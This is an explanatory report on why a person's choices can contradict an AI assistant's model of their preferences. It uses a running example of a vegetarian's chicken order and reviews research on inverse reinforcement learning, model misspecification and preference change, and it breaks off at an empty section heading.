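# Why a person's choices contradict an assistant's model of their preferences, and how to tell the reasons apart

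## What does it mean for a choice to contradict a preference model?

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that uses what people say and do to work out what they want. Social networks already use people's past behaviour to pick the posts and advertisements they see. Mistakes do more harm when a system acts instead of only recommending. An *assistant* is an AI system that acts for one person, using what it has learned about that person's preferences. It relies on a *preference model*, which combines an estimate of how the person ranks outcomes with an assumption about how that ranking produces choices. Sooner or later the person chooses or says something to which the preference model gave a low probability, which is called a *mismatch*.

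Mara's assistant orders her food. For two years she chose only vegetarian meals, about five hundred of them, and the assistant came to expect vegetarian orders. Tonight she asks for a chicken dish. Her reason for choosing it determines what the assistant should expect tomorrow and whether it should say anything to her before the kitchen starts cooking.

### Five stories about one chicken dish

Perhaps Mara objects to factory farming rather than to meat itself, and for two years every menu she saw offered only factory-farmed meat. Tonight's chicken comes from a smallholding whose owner she knows. Her preferences haven't changed since last week. The assistant labeled her "vegetarian" because it couldn't have learned the distinction from her earlier orders. This is a case of *complexity*, in which a person's preferences depend on something the preference model leaves out.

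Or she has *changed preferences*, meaning that she now ranks the outcomes differently from when the assistant learned the model. Her conviction about eating animals wore off over the winter, and by about February the preference model was no longer accurate. She knows everything she knew before, but she now prefers a good roast chicken to a good lentil curry.

In another version of the case, Mara has felt tired for months, and a colleague has suggested that her diet might be to blame. She doesn't know whether it is, and she hasn't decided how much her principles would weigh if it were. She orders the chicken to see what happens. Her reason is *uncertainty*, which can mean not knowing the relevant facts, not knowing what one wants, or not having settled it.

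A *false belief* can produce the same order. Mara is sure that "chicken" on this restaurant's menu means soya, because until last month the restaurant cooked only with plant-based substitutes, but it now means real chicken. Unlike the tired Mara, she has no doubts about her order, and she would be upset to find out what was in it.

Finally, Mara may have just finished a night shift, been too tired to read through a menu of 140 dishes, and accepted the dish that the app had preselected. If she had been rested, she would have found the aubergine on the second page. *Incapacity* covers any case in which a person cannot work out, decide on or carry out the option they would prefer. It can be brief, as it is here, or lasting, as when failing eyesight makes the menu unreadable.

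### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

The stories are easier to compare if we separate three meanings of "preference". Mara's *stated preference* is what she says she wants. Her *revealed preference* is the ranking that would explain her choices if she had chosen well by her own standards. Her *informed preference* is what she would want if she had true beliefs and enough time and ability to think. After the night shift, her revealed preference is for chicken, but her stated and informed preferences are still for the aubergine. If her conviction wore off in February and she still calls herself a vegetarian out of habit, her stated preference is out of date.

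The "if" in the definition of revealed preference matters a good deal. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, describe four companies that switched their retirement savings plans from opt-in to automatic enrolment. Under opt-in, between 25% and 43% of employees belonged to the plan six months after joining the firm. Under automatic enrolment the figure was between 86% and 96%. Someone who read both sets of choices as the employees' true wishes would have to conclude that most of them did not want to save and also that nearly all of them did, when what had changed was the default. (Beshears and colleagues use "informed preference" more narrowly, for a choice by someone with training in the matter.)

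A mismatch can appear in what a person does, as with Mara's chicken order, or in what she says, as when Mara announces that she no longer minds meat but keeps ordering vegetarian food. What a person says and what she does can also each be clear enough but disagree. At one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two-thirds of survey respondents said they saved too little. A third of that group planned to raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit. *Nudging to donate organs*, an article on consent to organ donation, cites a study in which most consumers said they would abandon a brand over child labour, but noticeably fewer did so.

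Either a person's past choices or their stated preferences can be the better guide to what they will choose next. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent (built on Claude Opus 4.5, a large language model) received a person's past choices, and another received the written instructions. The agent given past choices correctly predicted 74% of the person's next 13 choices, and the agent given instructions predicted 71%. Two past choices were enough to predict as accurately as the written instructions. For about a quarter of the participants, though, the written instructions gave better predictions. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they picked the better one no more reliably than chance.

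The experiment was biased against instructions, though, because it scored both agents against what people went on to choose. An instruction that truthfully described what someone wanted would lose points wherever that person then chose badly. The experiment therefore measures how well each channel predicts revealed preferences, which may not be the right measure for Mara's dinner.

What it does call for is partly a moral question. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six things that an AI system could follow. Instructions are the simplest, and excessive literalism is their weakness: King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Intentions repair that, but a person can intend something on the strength of bad information, as Mara does when she takes the chicken for soya. Revealed preferences have the attraction that a machine can observe them as it goes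 along. Against them Gabriel objects that:

- many different goals fit the same behaviour, and everyday choices tell an assistant little about rare situations such as emergencies;
- people choose things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or a steep preference for the present;
- some preferences concern how other people should live, or aim to hurt them;
- people who have had little learn to want little.

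Informed preferences avoid many of the errors that come from ignorance and poor reasoning, but nobody can observe them directly in behaviour. Someone has to correct for those errors when interpreting what the person does, and the corrections could be wrong. A person who is fully informed and thinks clearly may still want to harm themselves or others. Gabriel's fifth candidate, the person's well-being, guards against self-harm but does not settle what the person is entitled to at others' expense. He ultimately favours the sixth, values, in the form of principles that allow a person to give directions within limits, and he concedes that this raises the question of whose principles they should be.

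Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences of any kind can be the target for an assistant with a broad remit. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that these preferences shift with time and context, and that such an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. They would reserve learned numerical rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Their objection has some force even for dinner, which looks like a narrow task, because Mara may hold her vegetarianism as a principle that she won't trade for any amount of flavour.

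Informed preference remains the most useful standard for the more limited task of sorting out mismatches. By that standard, choosing the chicken from the smallholding is not a mistake, and neither is choosing chicken after her convictions have lapsed. In both cases Mara gets what she wants, and the assistant had her ranking wrong. The supposed soya and the night-shift dish are mistakes, and in those cases the assistant may have had her ranking right. If Mara is tired and has not made up her mind, she may not yet have a settled informed preference.

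### How surprising is the order?

Judging that a choice has "low probability" requires a number, which usually comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring the rewards an agent pursues from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards and the system learns behaviour that earns them. In outline, the assistant starts with many candidate rankings, each with an initial probability. It calculates how likely Mara would have been to make her recorded choices if each ranking were hers. It then raises the probability of the rankings under which those choices were likely and lowers the rest.

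The step in the middle requires a *planner*, the process, rational or not, that turns a person's preferences into behaviour. The standard choice is a one-line formula, which Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write in essentially this form:

P(a) ∝ exp(α·EU(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person picks option a. EU(a) is its expected utility, which is the average value the person places on its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they think each one is. The *choice precision*, α, measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher expected utility. When α is zero, they choose at random, and as α grows without limit, the probability that they pick the better option approaches 1. Other authors write β for α and call the rule softmax or Boltzmann rationality. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount, researchers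 have justified the rule in several ways, including as the least committal distribution that fits certain facts about observed behaviour. Researchers also apply the rule to direct comparisons ("I like this one better"), so an assistant can score a surprising remark the same way as a surprising order.

With two options the formula reduces to

P(chicken) = 1 / (1 + exp(α·gap))

where the gap is the expected utility of the curry minus that of the chicken. Suppose the preference model puts the curry at 2 and the chicken at 0, in arbitrary units. If α is 0, the chance of chicken is 50%. If α is 1, it is about 12%, and if α is 3, it falls to 0.25%, or one order in 400. An assistant that treats anything under 1% as a mismatch will therefore react when α times the gap exceeds about 4.6, and not before. Only the product counts. Twice the gap with half the precision gives the same predictions, so a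 mild preference in a careful chooser looks just like a strong preference in a careless one.

The two years of orders help to determine that product. At α = 1 the model predicts about 60 chicken dishes in 500 orders, and there were none, so 1 is far too low. At α = 3 it predicts one or two. An order with a probability of 0.25% is surprising on its own, but the chance of at least one like it in 500 orders is about 71%. Tonight's chicken could therefore be one of the rare orders the model allows for. Three in a row would be much harder to explain that way, because the chance is about one in 66 million.

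All of this assumed that Mara knows what she is ordering. Suppose instead that she is 90% sure the "chicken" is soya, and that she values the soya dish at 3 and real chicken at 0. The expected utility of the order is now 2.7, which beats the curry. With the same tastes and the same α of 3, the probability of the order rises from 0.25% to 89%. The order no longer contradicts the assistant's model, and the assistant has changed only its assumption about what she believes, not its estimate of what she likes.

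A low α can also make a mismatch disappear, and much more easily, because no choice is surprising under a noisy enough model. But people's departures from their own preferences are seldom random. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A learner that allows only for random error will infer that the person likes smoking, and it will predict the next cigarette very well. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, make a related point that an emergency doctor who ignores certain data or gives some evidence too much weight is far more plausible than one who leaves obvious heart attacks untreated at random. An assistant can check whether any ranking it has considered explains the choice, and flag the mismatch if none does, instead of assuming more noise. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes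 robot-teaching methods that work this way.

How the assistant explains Mara's choice will depend on what it already knows about her. Evans and colleagues drew a map on which a figure sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Some participants had seen two earlier walks that showed the figure liked the café, and knew that it was familiar with the area. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. Another 31 people, who saw the walk without that background, favoured the explanations that the figure did not know a nearer branch of the doughnut shop was open, or that it liked this branch better. The comparison is loose, because the first group rated ready-made explanations and the second wrote their own. But it suggests that people explain the same walk by weakness, ignorance or taste depending on what else they have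 been told, and an assistant with two years of receipts is in a similar position.

### Five reasons and what each one asks for

Each reason suggests a different first correction. The last column of the table shows what happens if the assistant skips the diagnosis and starts ordering chicken.

| Reason | What is true of Mara | First correction | If the assistant just switches to chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
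| Complexity | She objects to factory farming, not to meat | Enlarge the model: add the missing feature | She gets factory-farmed chicken |
| Changed preferences | She now ranks chicken above curry | Update the model: give recent choices more weight | She gets what she wants |
| Uncertainty | She does not know whether her diet makes her tired, or how much she would mind eating meat | Keep options open, or supply information | An experiment hardens into a habit |
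| False belief | She is sure the chicken is soya | Correct the belief | She goes on eating meat without knowing it |
| Incapacity | She is too exhausted to search the menu | Help her choose or act: a shortlist, or a reminder of her usual dish | Whatever the app preselected becomes her "taste" |

Switching to chicken works in one of the five rows. Sending curry despite the order fails in that row and also overrides a woman who wanted to try something.

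The same order can have more than one reason, and one reason can lead to another. Mara may be too tired to read the menu properly and so come to believe that the chicken is soya. Or she may be uncertain of her preferences, try chicken a few times and find that she likes it, so that by summer her preferences have changed. Examples from retirement saving are less tidy. Beshears and colleagues report that difficult decisions make people delay, which leaves more of them with the default. (They call such decisions "complex", but the difficulty of a problem belongs under incapacity, since "complexity" in the table describes the preferences.) They also report that some people take a default for a considered recommendation, which it may not be, so incapacity and false belief can both lead people to keep the default. Beshears and colleagues also point out that a low savings rate could come from a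 household that cares little about the future and foresees its medical bills, or from one that cares a great deal and underestimates them.

This report groups five reasons that researchers mostly study separately. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) covers some of them with three obstacles: preferences that shift after a person has made some decisions, a way of deciding that lies outside the models under consideration, and noise. The first two correspond to change and complexity, and noise would have to include much of the rest of the table. Beliefs are largely studied on their own. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements train an AI system. It reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about the system's abilities changed the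 preferences they gave. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) addresses unsettled wants. It shows how a person may favour one option today and another tomorrow if a questionnaire forces her to choose between options she cannot compare.

This division of labour limits a learner to the explanations that its designers gave it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier methods, including some that model people's errors in detail, assume that a person's way of behaving stays fixed. If a person gave up a conviction, such a method would have to explain the change as some kind of error. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) observes that a robot cannot tell from a person's demonstrations of a task alone whether the person cared little about some feature or was just not attending to it. The robot should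 give the feature a lower weight in its model in the first case, but ask the person about it in the second.

The table omits four other reasons a chicken dish might appear on Mara's account. She may have tapped the wrong line, which the noise in the choice rule accounts for fairly well if such slips are rare. The record may be wrong because a friend used her phone or the restaurant mislabelled the dish. Someone may have pressured her into ordering it, in which case the order follows that person's ranking. An assistant should try to rule these out early, since a quick look at the order is sometimes enough.

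The fourth is deliberate signalling. Mara orders the chicken because she knows that the assistant is watching and wants it to stop offering her lentils. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would if unobserved. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes an alternative, the assistance game, in which a machine that is unsure of a person's goals tries to serve them, and the person may act partly to teach it. The basic version assumes that the person knows their own goals and pursues them. A forum post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, points out that when this is untrue, the machine could legitimately take either the stated or the revealed preferences for the real ones, so the framework does not settle which should count for more.

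## Are the preferences more complex than the model?

In the smallholding story, "contains meat" and "comes from a factory farm" applied to the same dishes on every menu Mara had seen, so either label predicted all five hundred of her orders. A thousand more orders from the same menus would have made the assistant more confident that Mara avoids meat, but no more likely to be right.

That model lacked a feature of the food. A model can also lack a context, such as who is coming to dinner, or be wrong about what else Mara could have ordered. A mistake about her options can mislead an assistant even when its candidate rankings include hers, whereas a model that lacks a feature or context that matters to her leaves her ranking out altogether. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* simulated missing features with artificial decision-makers who used features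 that the learner could not see. The more features the learner lacked, the worse it predicted. Choosing its own questions normally lets a learner ask far fewer than it would at random, but this advantage also shrank as more features were missing. At best, such a learner settles on the least bad ranking it can represent.

### Chicken for the guests

Suppose the assistant now knows about farms but does not look at Mara's calendar. Over ten evenings, she orders chicken the five times she has guests and curry the five times she eats alone.

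A model with no variable for guests can at best assign each order a probability of 0.5, so the sequence of ten orders has a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.001. A model that includes guests and assigns each order a probability of 0.9 raises this to 0.9^10, or about 0.35, which is about 357 times higher.

This slightly overstates the case for the guest model, because somebody picked 0.9 after seeing how well the guests fitted. A fairer test averages each model's result over every probability from 0 to 1. The orders then have a probability of 1 in 2,772 without the guest variable and 1 in 36 with it, a ratio of 77, which is still strong evidence for the guest model.

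Observing more evenings of the same kind does not fix a model that leaves out guests. After ten orders, the model estimates the share of chicken at 50%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. After a thousand, the standard error is 1.6 points. By then the assistant is almost certain that Mara is indifferent between the two dishes, although she prefers one of them every evening. If she has more guests in December, the share of chicken will rise, and the assistant may conclude that her tastes are changing.

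The choice rule uses only the difference in value between two dishes, so a term that makes every dinner more valuable when guests come will cancel out. The model needs a term for guests and chicken together, which statisticians call an interaction. In an example from *On the Pros and Cons*, a person deciding who should receive a kidney might give more weight to a patient's dependants if the patient is young. In the paper's simulations, accuracy fell as the number of interactions the model left out grew.

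### An omelette every night

With more than two dishes, ignoring the context can do something odder than make Mara look indifferent. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on modelling people's judgements about humanitarian aid, restates a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues. It applies when preferences depend on a context that the learner does not observe, and the learner fits a single set of utilities to choices between pairs. Those utilities then amount to a Borda count, which gives each option a point for every rival it beats and averages the points over the contexts. Suppose Mara has guests on half her evenings, and every pair of dishes comes up equally often:

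| Dish | Points when alone | Points with guests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Omelette | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Soup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The omelette ranks highest when Mara's preferences are averaged across evenings, so the assistant would order it every night, although it is never what she wants most. *AllotNet* raises the same problem for judgements from many cultures, where averaging them could produce a rule that none of those cultures holds.

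Recent methods replace the single ranking with several. *MiCRo* (2025) mixes rankings in proportions that depend on the prompt given to a language model, and *AllotNet* does something similar using whatever circumstances are on record. An assistant built this way could keep one ranking for guests and another for evenings alone, but it would need the calendar to switch between them.

The assistant could still get a hint that something is missing. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that choices of the best of three options can show whether a person's liking for one option rises and falls with their liking for another, which choices between two cannot. Suppose the menu has curry, roast chicken and grilled chicken, and the two chicken dishes are equally good. When offered any two of them over many evenings, Mara picks each half the time.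 A single ranking with random error fits those choices perfectly, and predicts that she will pick each dish a third of the time when all three are available. In fact she will order curry on half the evenings and each chicken dish on a quarter. The extra curry shows that something moves her liking for both chicken dishes together, though not what it is.

### A hundred irrelevant variables

If missing variables do so much harm, it is tempting to add every variable the assistant can find: the weather, the football results, whether Mara's train was late. Imagine a hundred yes/no facts that have nothing to do with dinner, each as likely to be "yes" as "no" on any evening. The chance that a particular one divides the ten orders perfectly, with all the chicken on one side and all the curry on the other, is 2 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the hundred does so is

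1 − (511/512)^100 ≈ 18%

(If each fact were "yes" on exactly five of the ten evenings, the figure would be 55%.) A late train that fitted by luck would get the same 357-fold advantage as the guests.

One protection is to give each extra variable a lower initial probability than the simple model, which has none. Suppose the assistant gives a hundred candidate variables the same total initial probability as the simple model, divided equally among them. Each candidate then starts at a hundredth of the simple model's probability, so a ratio of 77 is not quite enough to make it as probable as the simple model. Ten more orders that fit the guest pattern would raise the ratio to about 32,000, which is more than enough. A variable that fitted the first ten orders by luck has only about one chance in a thousand of fitting the next ten as well.

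Some candidate features can start with more weight than others, since common sense suggests that guests matter more to a dinner order than football. *Asking Smarter Questions* builds this common sense into a robot. A language model estimates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant, and the robot starts with weights close to zero for the features that are likely irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about features the person taught well and discards what it learned about those they taught badly, so that it can focus its questions on the latter. The standard approach keeps everything the person's demonstrations seemed to show, including chance correlations. In simulations with few questions, the new starting point did up to 30.8% better than the standard approach.

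### When no candidate fits

All this assumes that somebody has thought of the guests. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, looked for a way to notice that a variable is missing without knowing which one. Their tool is the choice precision α. Many methods fix α in advance, but theirs estimates it for each candidate preference. For a robot arm carrying a cup, it works like this:

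1. List the candidates. The robot knew three features (efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop), which gave 19 combinations of weights. Bobu and colleagues scaled all of them to the same overall size, because only the product of α and the gap affects the predictions.
2. Pair each candidate with nine values of α, from 0.01 to 100, and give all 171 pairs the same initial probability.
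3. Watch the person guide the arm, and calculate how probable each pair makes that path, compared with 1,500 other paths.
4. Raise the probability of the pairs that made the path likely and lower the rest.
5. Find the most probable α for each candidate. If it is below a chosen threshold for every one of them, raise a flag.

A candidate that is wrong about what the person wants gives high probability to paths they did not take, so it fits better at a low α, where no path is very unlikely. If all the candidates fit best at a low α, the right one is probably not on the list. When α is close to zero, the candidates also make nearly identical predictions, so the robot learns very little about which candidate is better from behaviour that it cannot explain.

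The same is true of Mara's ten orders. If the only candidates are "curry is better" and "chicken is better", both fit best when α is zero. With a gap of 1 between the dishes, the candidate "chicken with guests, curry alone" gives each order its probability of 0.9 when α is about 2.2.

Bobu and colleagues tried the method on 12 people, and it behaved as it should. The participants guided the arm by hand from a shelf to a table with a laptop in the way. When they were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 produced paths that gave the correct candidate a high α. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that the robot had no feature for, their paths made all the candidates about equally probable, at the lowest values of α.

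It did worse in two further tests. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the robot concluded from them with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. As in the factory-farm problem, a feature on the list stood in for one that was not. In the other test, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's list included that feature, but under its formula the ideal path drops to the table at once, whereas most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt at several things, and the correct candidate stood out only when the robot combined all 12 demonstrations.

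The table test shows that a low α cannot identify complexity by itself. The right candidate was on the list, but the fit was still poor because people did not move as the formula predicted. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate a missing preference from a wrong assumption about the planner. Noise and incapacity also lower α. If Mara were too exhausted to compare the dishes and tapped at random, she could also end up with five chickens and five curries, and both simple candidates would again fit best at an α of zero. Someone would have to check the orders against the guests to tell random taps from a more complex preference, because random taps would match the guest evenings in only one of every 1,024 runs of ten orders.

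A dinner order also carries much less information than the path of an arm. "Mara likes chicken" explains tonight's order well at a high α, so the assistant can't detect a problem from the first surprising dish alone. It can detect one only when no single candidate fits all the orders.

In a further study, 12 participants corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the version that estimated α ended up closer to the desired behaviour than a version that trusted every push. When the robot had the feature, the two versions did not differ significantly. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the estimated α, but they did not rate the robot as better at the task or at understanding them. That makes sense, because ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning something wrong but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

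*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) goes further by giving each feature its own α. Features a person attends to vary little from one demonstration to the next, while the others vary widely. So the robot compares the variation it observes with simulated examples of both cases, then names the doubtful features and asks for demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and with a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences better than untargeted requests did. But the robot starts from a list of features supplied by a designer or a language model. It could discover that Mara has never shown whether she minds spicy food, but not that she cares about farms if farms were not on the list.

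### What else could she have ordered?

An assistant can have every feature right and still misread a choice because it is wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping without noticing a cheaper, fuller packet in dull wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

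The assistant can even learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose the kitchen has run out of everything vegetarian, and Mara chooses chicken over beef and lamb. The assistant has only the front page of the menu, and assumes she chose among curry, aubergine and chicken. Chicken was the best dish she could get, but she likes it least of those three. The assistant will wrongly conclude that she prefers it to the two vegetarian dishes. If it had assumed she was choosing from the whole menu, it would still have wrongly placed chicken above curry, but it would have correctly placed chicken above beef.

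Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on grids with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best path from one set, and a robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another. They measured regret, the score that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true options. They ran 24 cases of each kind:

| What the robot got wrong | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| It assumed extra options, but the person did have the best one | −0.04 |
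| It left out some options, but the person did have the best one | 0.04 |
| It assumed extra options, including a best one that the person did not have | 0.23 |
| It assumed a best option that the person did not have, and left out some that they did | 2.06 |

The front-page error belongs in the bottom row. The average regret in that row is high because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7, while the median regret was zero for every kind of error. Based on these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer should err towards assuming too many options. They drew most of the option sets at random, so the results don't measure how often each error happens to real people. Still, the advice is easy to follow at dinner, and so is checking what the kitchen had left. When someone chooses an option that the assistant thought was unavailable, the choice immediately shows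 that the assistant's list is wrong.

*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) considers an AI agent that misreads the menu of options when it chooses for someone. The paper shows that the agent's recommendations can all match the person's preferences even though its underlying ranking is different.

Their theorems are about choices from menus in general, so they also apply to an assistant watching Mara. Suppose she picks curry from a short menu, and chicken from a longer one that includes everything on the short one. If anyone who considers a dish on a short menu also considers it on a longer one, then Mara considered curry both times and must prefer chicken to it, whatever else she overlooked. That assumption seems reasonable for software, but a tired person reading a menu of 140 dishes could miss one they would have considered on a short menu. To recover the whole ranking and the misreading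 together, Kops and Tsakas need a much stronger condition, under which the only possible misreading is a consistent swap of labels.

### Widening the model, and what it costs

If a person's preferences are more complex than the model, the assistant should add variables to the model, and learn little from the surprising choice until it has. Mara still gets the chicken she ordered tonight. The assistant leaves its ranking almost unchanged and records the farm, the guests, and what else was available. Then it looks for a variable that would explain both this order and the earlier ones.

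Waiting for more orders may not be enough. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that learners should deliberately vary the factors they suspect, instead of collecting whatever choices come along. An assistant could show Mara the smallholding chicken, a factory-farmed chicken and the curry side by side when she is eating dinner alone. If she picks the smallholding chicken, the assistant learns that the guests were not the reason, which five hundred dinners without this test could not show.

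A wider model needs more data. Twenty yes/no variables that can all interact describe about a million kinds of evening, and Mara eats about a thousand dinners in three years. A wider model also gives the assistant more ways to be wrong and makes the next gap harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues point out that the richer the list of candidates, the more likely one of them is to fit any given behaviour, so α is less likely to be low when the model is missing something.

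Holding back also causes problems if Mara's convictions have simply worn off. An assistant that refuses to learn from her chicken orders will then keep suggesting lentils for weeks while it searches for a hidden variable. It may even find one that fits the data but is wrong. If the five chicken dinners were also the five most recent, "has guests" and "since last Thursday" divide the ten orders equally well.

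## Have the preferences changed?

Suppose Mara's last ten orders were five curries followed by five chicken dishes, and she ate all ten alone. A model that only counts dishes will represent her as indifferent between the two, as it did when it left out her guests. But the sequence suggests that her preference changed from curry to chicken around the sixth order.

Several other things can look like a changed ranking for a while. A week of hard training might give Mara a passing craving for meat. She might like curry and chicken almost equally, so her answer varies from one evening to the next. Or her circumstances might have changed while her preferences stayed the same. If she always picks the best dish under £12 and the curry has gone up to £13, she will switch to chicken without changing her mind about either dish. The assistant can check for this by offering her the old choice again. If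 the curry drops back to £11 and Mara goes back to it, her preferences were the same all along.

Passing states are harder to classify. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, mention someone who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want the assistant to serve another. They find it debatable whether this person's preferences have changed, and they think it strange to say preferences have changed when only beliefs about the world have. But current learning methods pick up hunger, mood and belief along with preferences, so they can record a change in preferences when only one of the others has shifted. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add a reversal that comes with time. People often plan to wait for the better of two outcomes while both are far off, then take the immediate one when the moment arrives. If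 Mara plans lentils every Sunday and orders chicken every Friday, she has the same conflict each week, and her preferences haven't changed.

### Five curries, then five chickens

Mara's preference could have changed in any of the nine gaps between her ten orders. In one model, she orders curry with probability 0.9 before the change and chicken with probability 0.9 after it. If the change falls in the middle gap, her orders are 357 times as likely under this model as under a fixed 50:50 model, the same ratio as for the guest model.

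The assistant found the middle gap by looking at the orders, though, so it should pay for the choice. If it spreads the initial probability equally over the nine dates, the middle one contributes

357 / 9 ≈ 40

and the change model still wins by about 40 to 1. The other eight dates fit less well, but together they raise the figure to about 50. Averaging over every probability from 0 to 1, as in the fairer test of the guest model, brings it down to about 13.

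This advantage comes entirely from the order of the dishes. If curry and chicken had alternated, the comparison would favor the fixed model by about 30 to 1. The fixed model gives both sequences the same probability, because it treats all 252 ways of arranging five curries and five chickens as equally likely.

An assistant with five hundred earlier vegetarian orders would react much sooner. Suppose it expects Mara to order chicken once in 400 orders if her preferences haven't changed and nine times in ten if they have, and it puts the chance of a change between any two orders at one in 1,000. The first chicken dish raises the probability of a change to about 27%, and a second in a row raises it to over 99%.

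That conclusion is premature, because the assistant has compared only two explanations. A craving would produce the same two orders, and the assistant can only tell it from a lasting change by waiting for more orders or asking the person. If a craving has a one-in-three chance of ending after each evening, it will last five evenings about 20% of the time and ten evenings about 2.6% of the time. Five chicken orders in a row therefore favour a lasting change over a craving by only about 5 to 1, and ten favour it by about 38 to 1.

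Waiting won't rule out another change that happened on the same date and lasted. Perhaps the app began to preselect chicken that day, the kitchen changed its curry recipe, or a new flatmate started ordering on Mara's account. Any of these would explain the split in the ten orders as well as a change in preferences would, and a hundred more chicken dinners wouldn't help tell them apart. The assistant needs an order for which the explanations predict different choices, such as one that Mara places through a different app. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of systems that learn in changing conditions, lists user preferences, instructions, software tools and the reliability of feedback among the things that can shift. It notes that systems in use often face several such changes at once.

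Preferences can also drift gradually, with no single date of change. In a simulation in *PREFER* (2026), a paper on personalised summaries of reviews, a user's interest moved steadily from one topic to another. The learned estimates lagged behind because feedback came only after each interaction. A version that varied what it showed recovered better than one that had settled early on a favourite. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) builds in such variety with a schedule that forces an ordinary learner to try options it currently rates lower. It also adds a detector that restarts the learner after a change. If an assistant sends Mara curry every night without asking, it can't learn that her taste for chicken is growing.

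### The same kidney decisions, up to ten times

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied how much people waver when the choice stays the same. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, the years already spent waiting and any past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, with up to three days between sessions. Six comparisons came back twice in every session, with the facts reordered and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not remember them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

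On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts favoured different patients. People who weighed more facts were less consistent, and people who took longer to answer were modestly less consistent.

These figures don't show that anyone's preferences changed. Under the choice rule, a person with fixed preferences goes against their usual answer 6% of the time if α times the gap is about 2.8, and 20% of the time if it is about 1.4.

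A second measure comes closer to detecting change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, then measured how well the models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak, at −0.12. If people only wavered at random, models from sessions ten days apart should agree about as well as models from sessions a couple of days apart.

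The researchers then divided the participants at the median on both measures:

| Group | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers, steady models | 147 | They came to rely on fewer facts |
| Steady answers, shifting models | 49 | They also came to rely on fewer facts, from a higher starting point |
| Wavering answers, steady models | 55 | They went on using many facts, with little change |
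| Wavering answers, shifting models | 153 | They used many facts and kept changing how much each one mattered |

The third group looks much like people with fixed preferences and some noise. The fourth could be people whose views were changing or people who answered carelessly. They spent less time on their answers than the third group, which fits carelessness.

Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. In one version, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the fourth group than for the first. GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, had a gap of only 5 points but predicted every group worse than the personal networks did. When the researchers trained a personal network on a single session and tested it on later ones, its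 errors for the fourth group rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant for three of the four starting sessions.

A participant who uses fewer facts in the fifth session may be tired, or she may have learned what matters to her (learning comes under uncertainty). Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should perhaps ignore simplification caused by tiredness but follow simplification caused by learning. They concede that choices alone, even over several sessions, don't show which happened. Their participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients over no more than two weeks, so the study provides little evidence about how much convictions change in a year.

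### When the assistant changes the person

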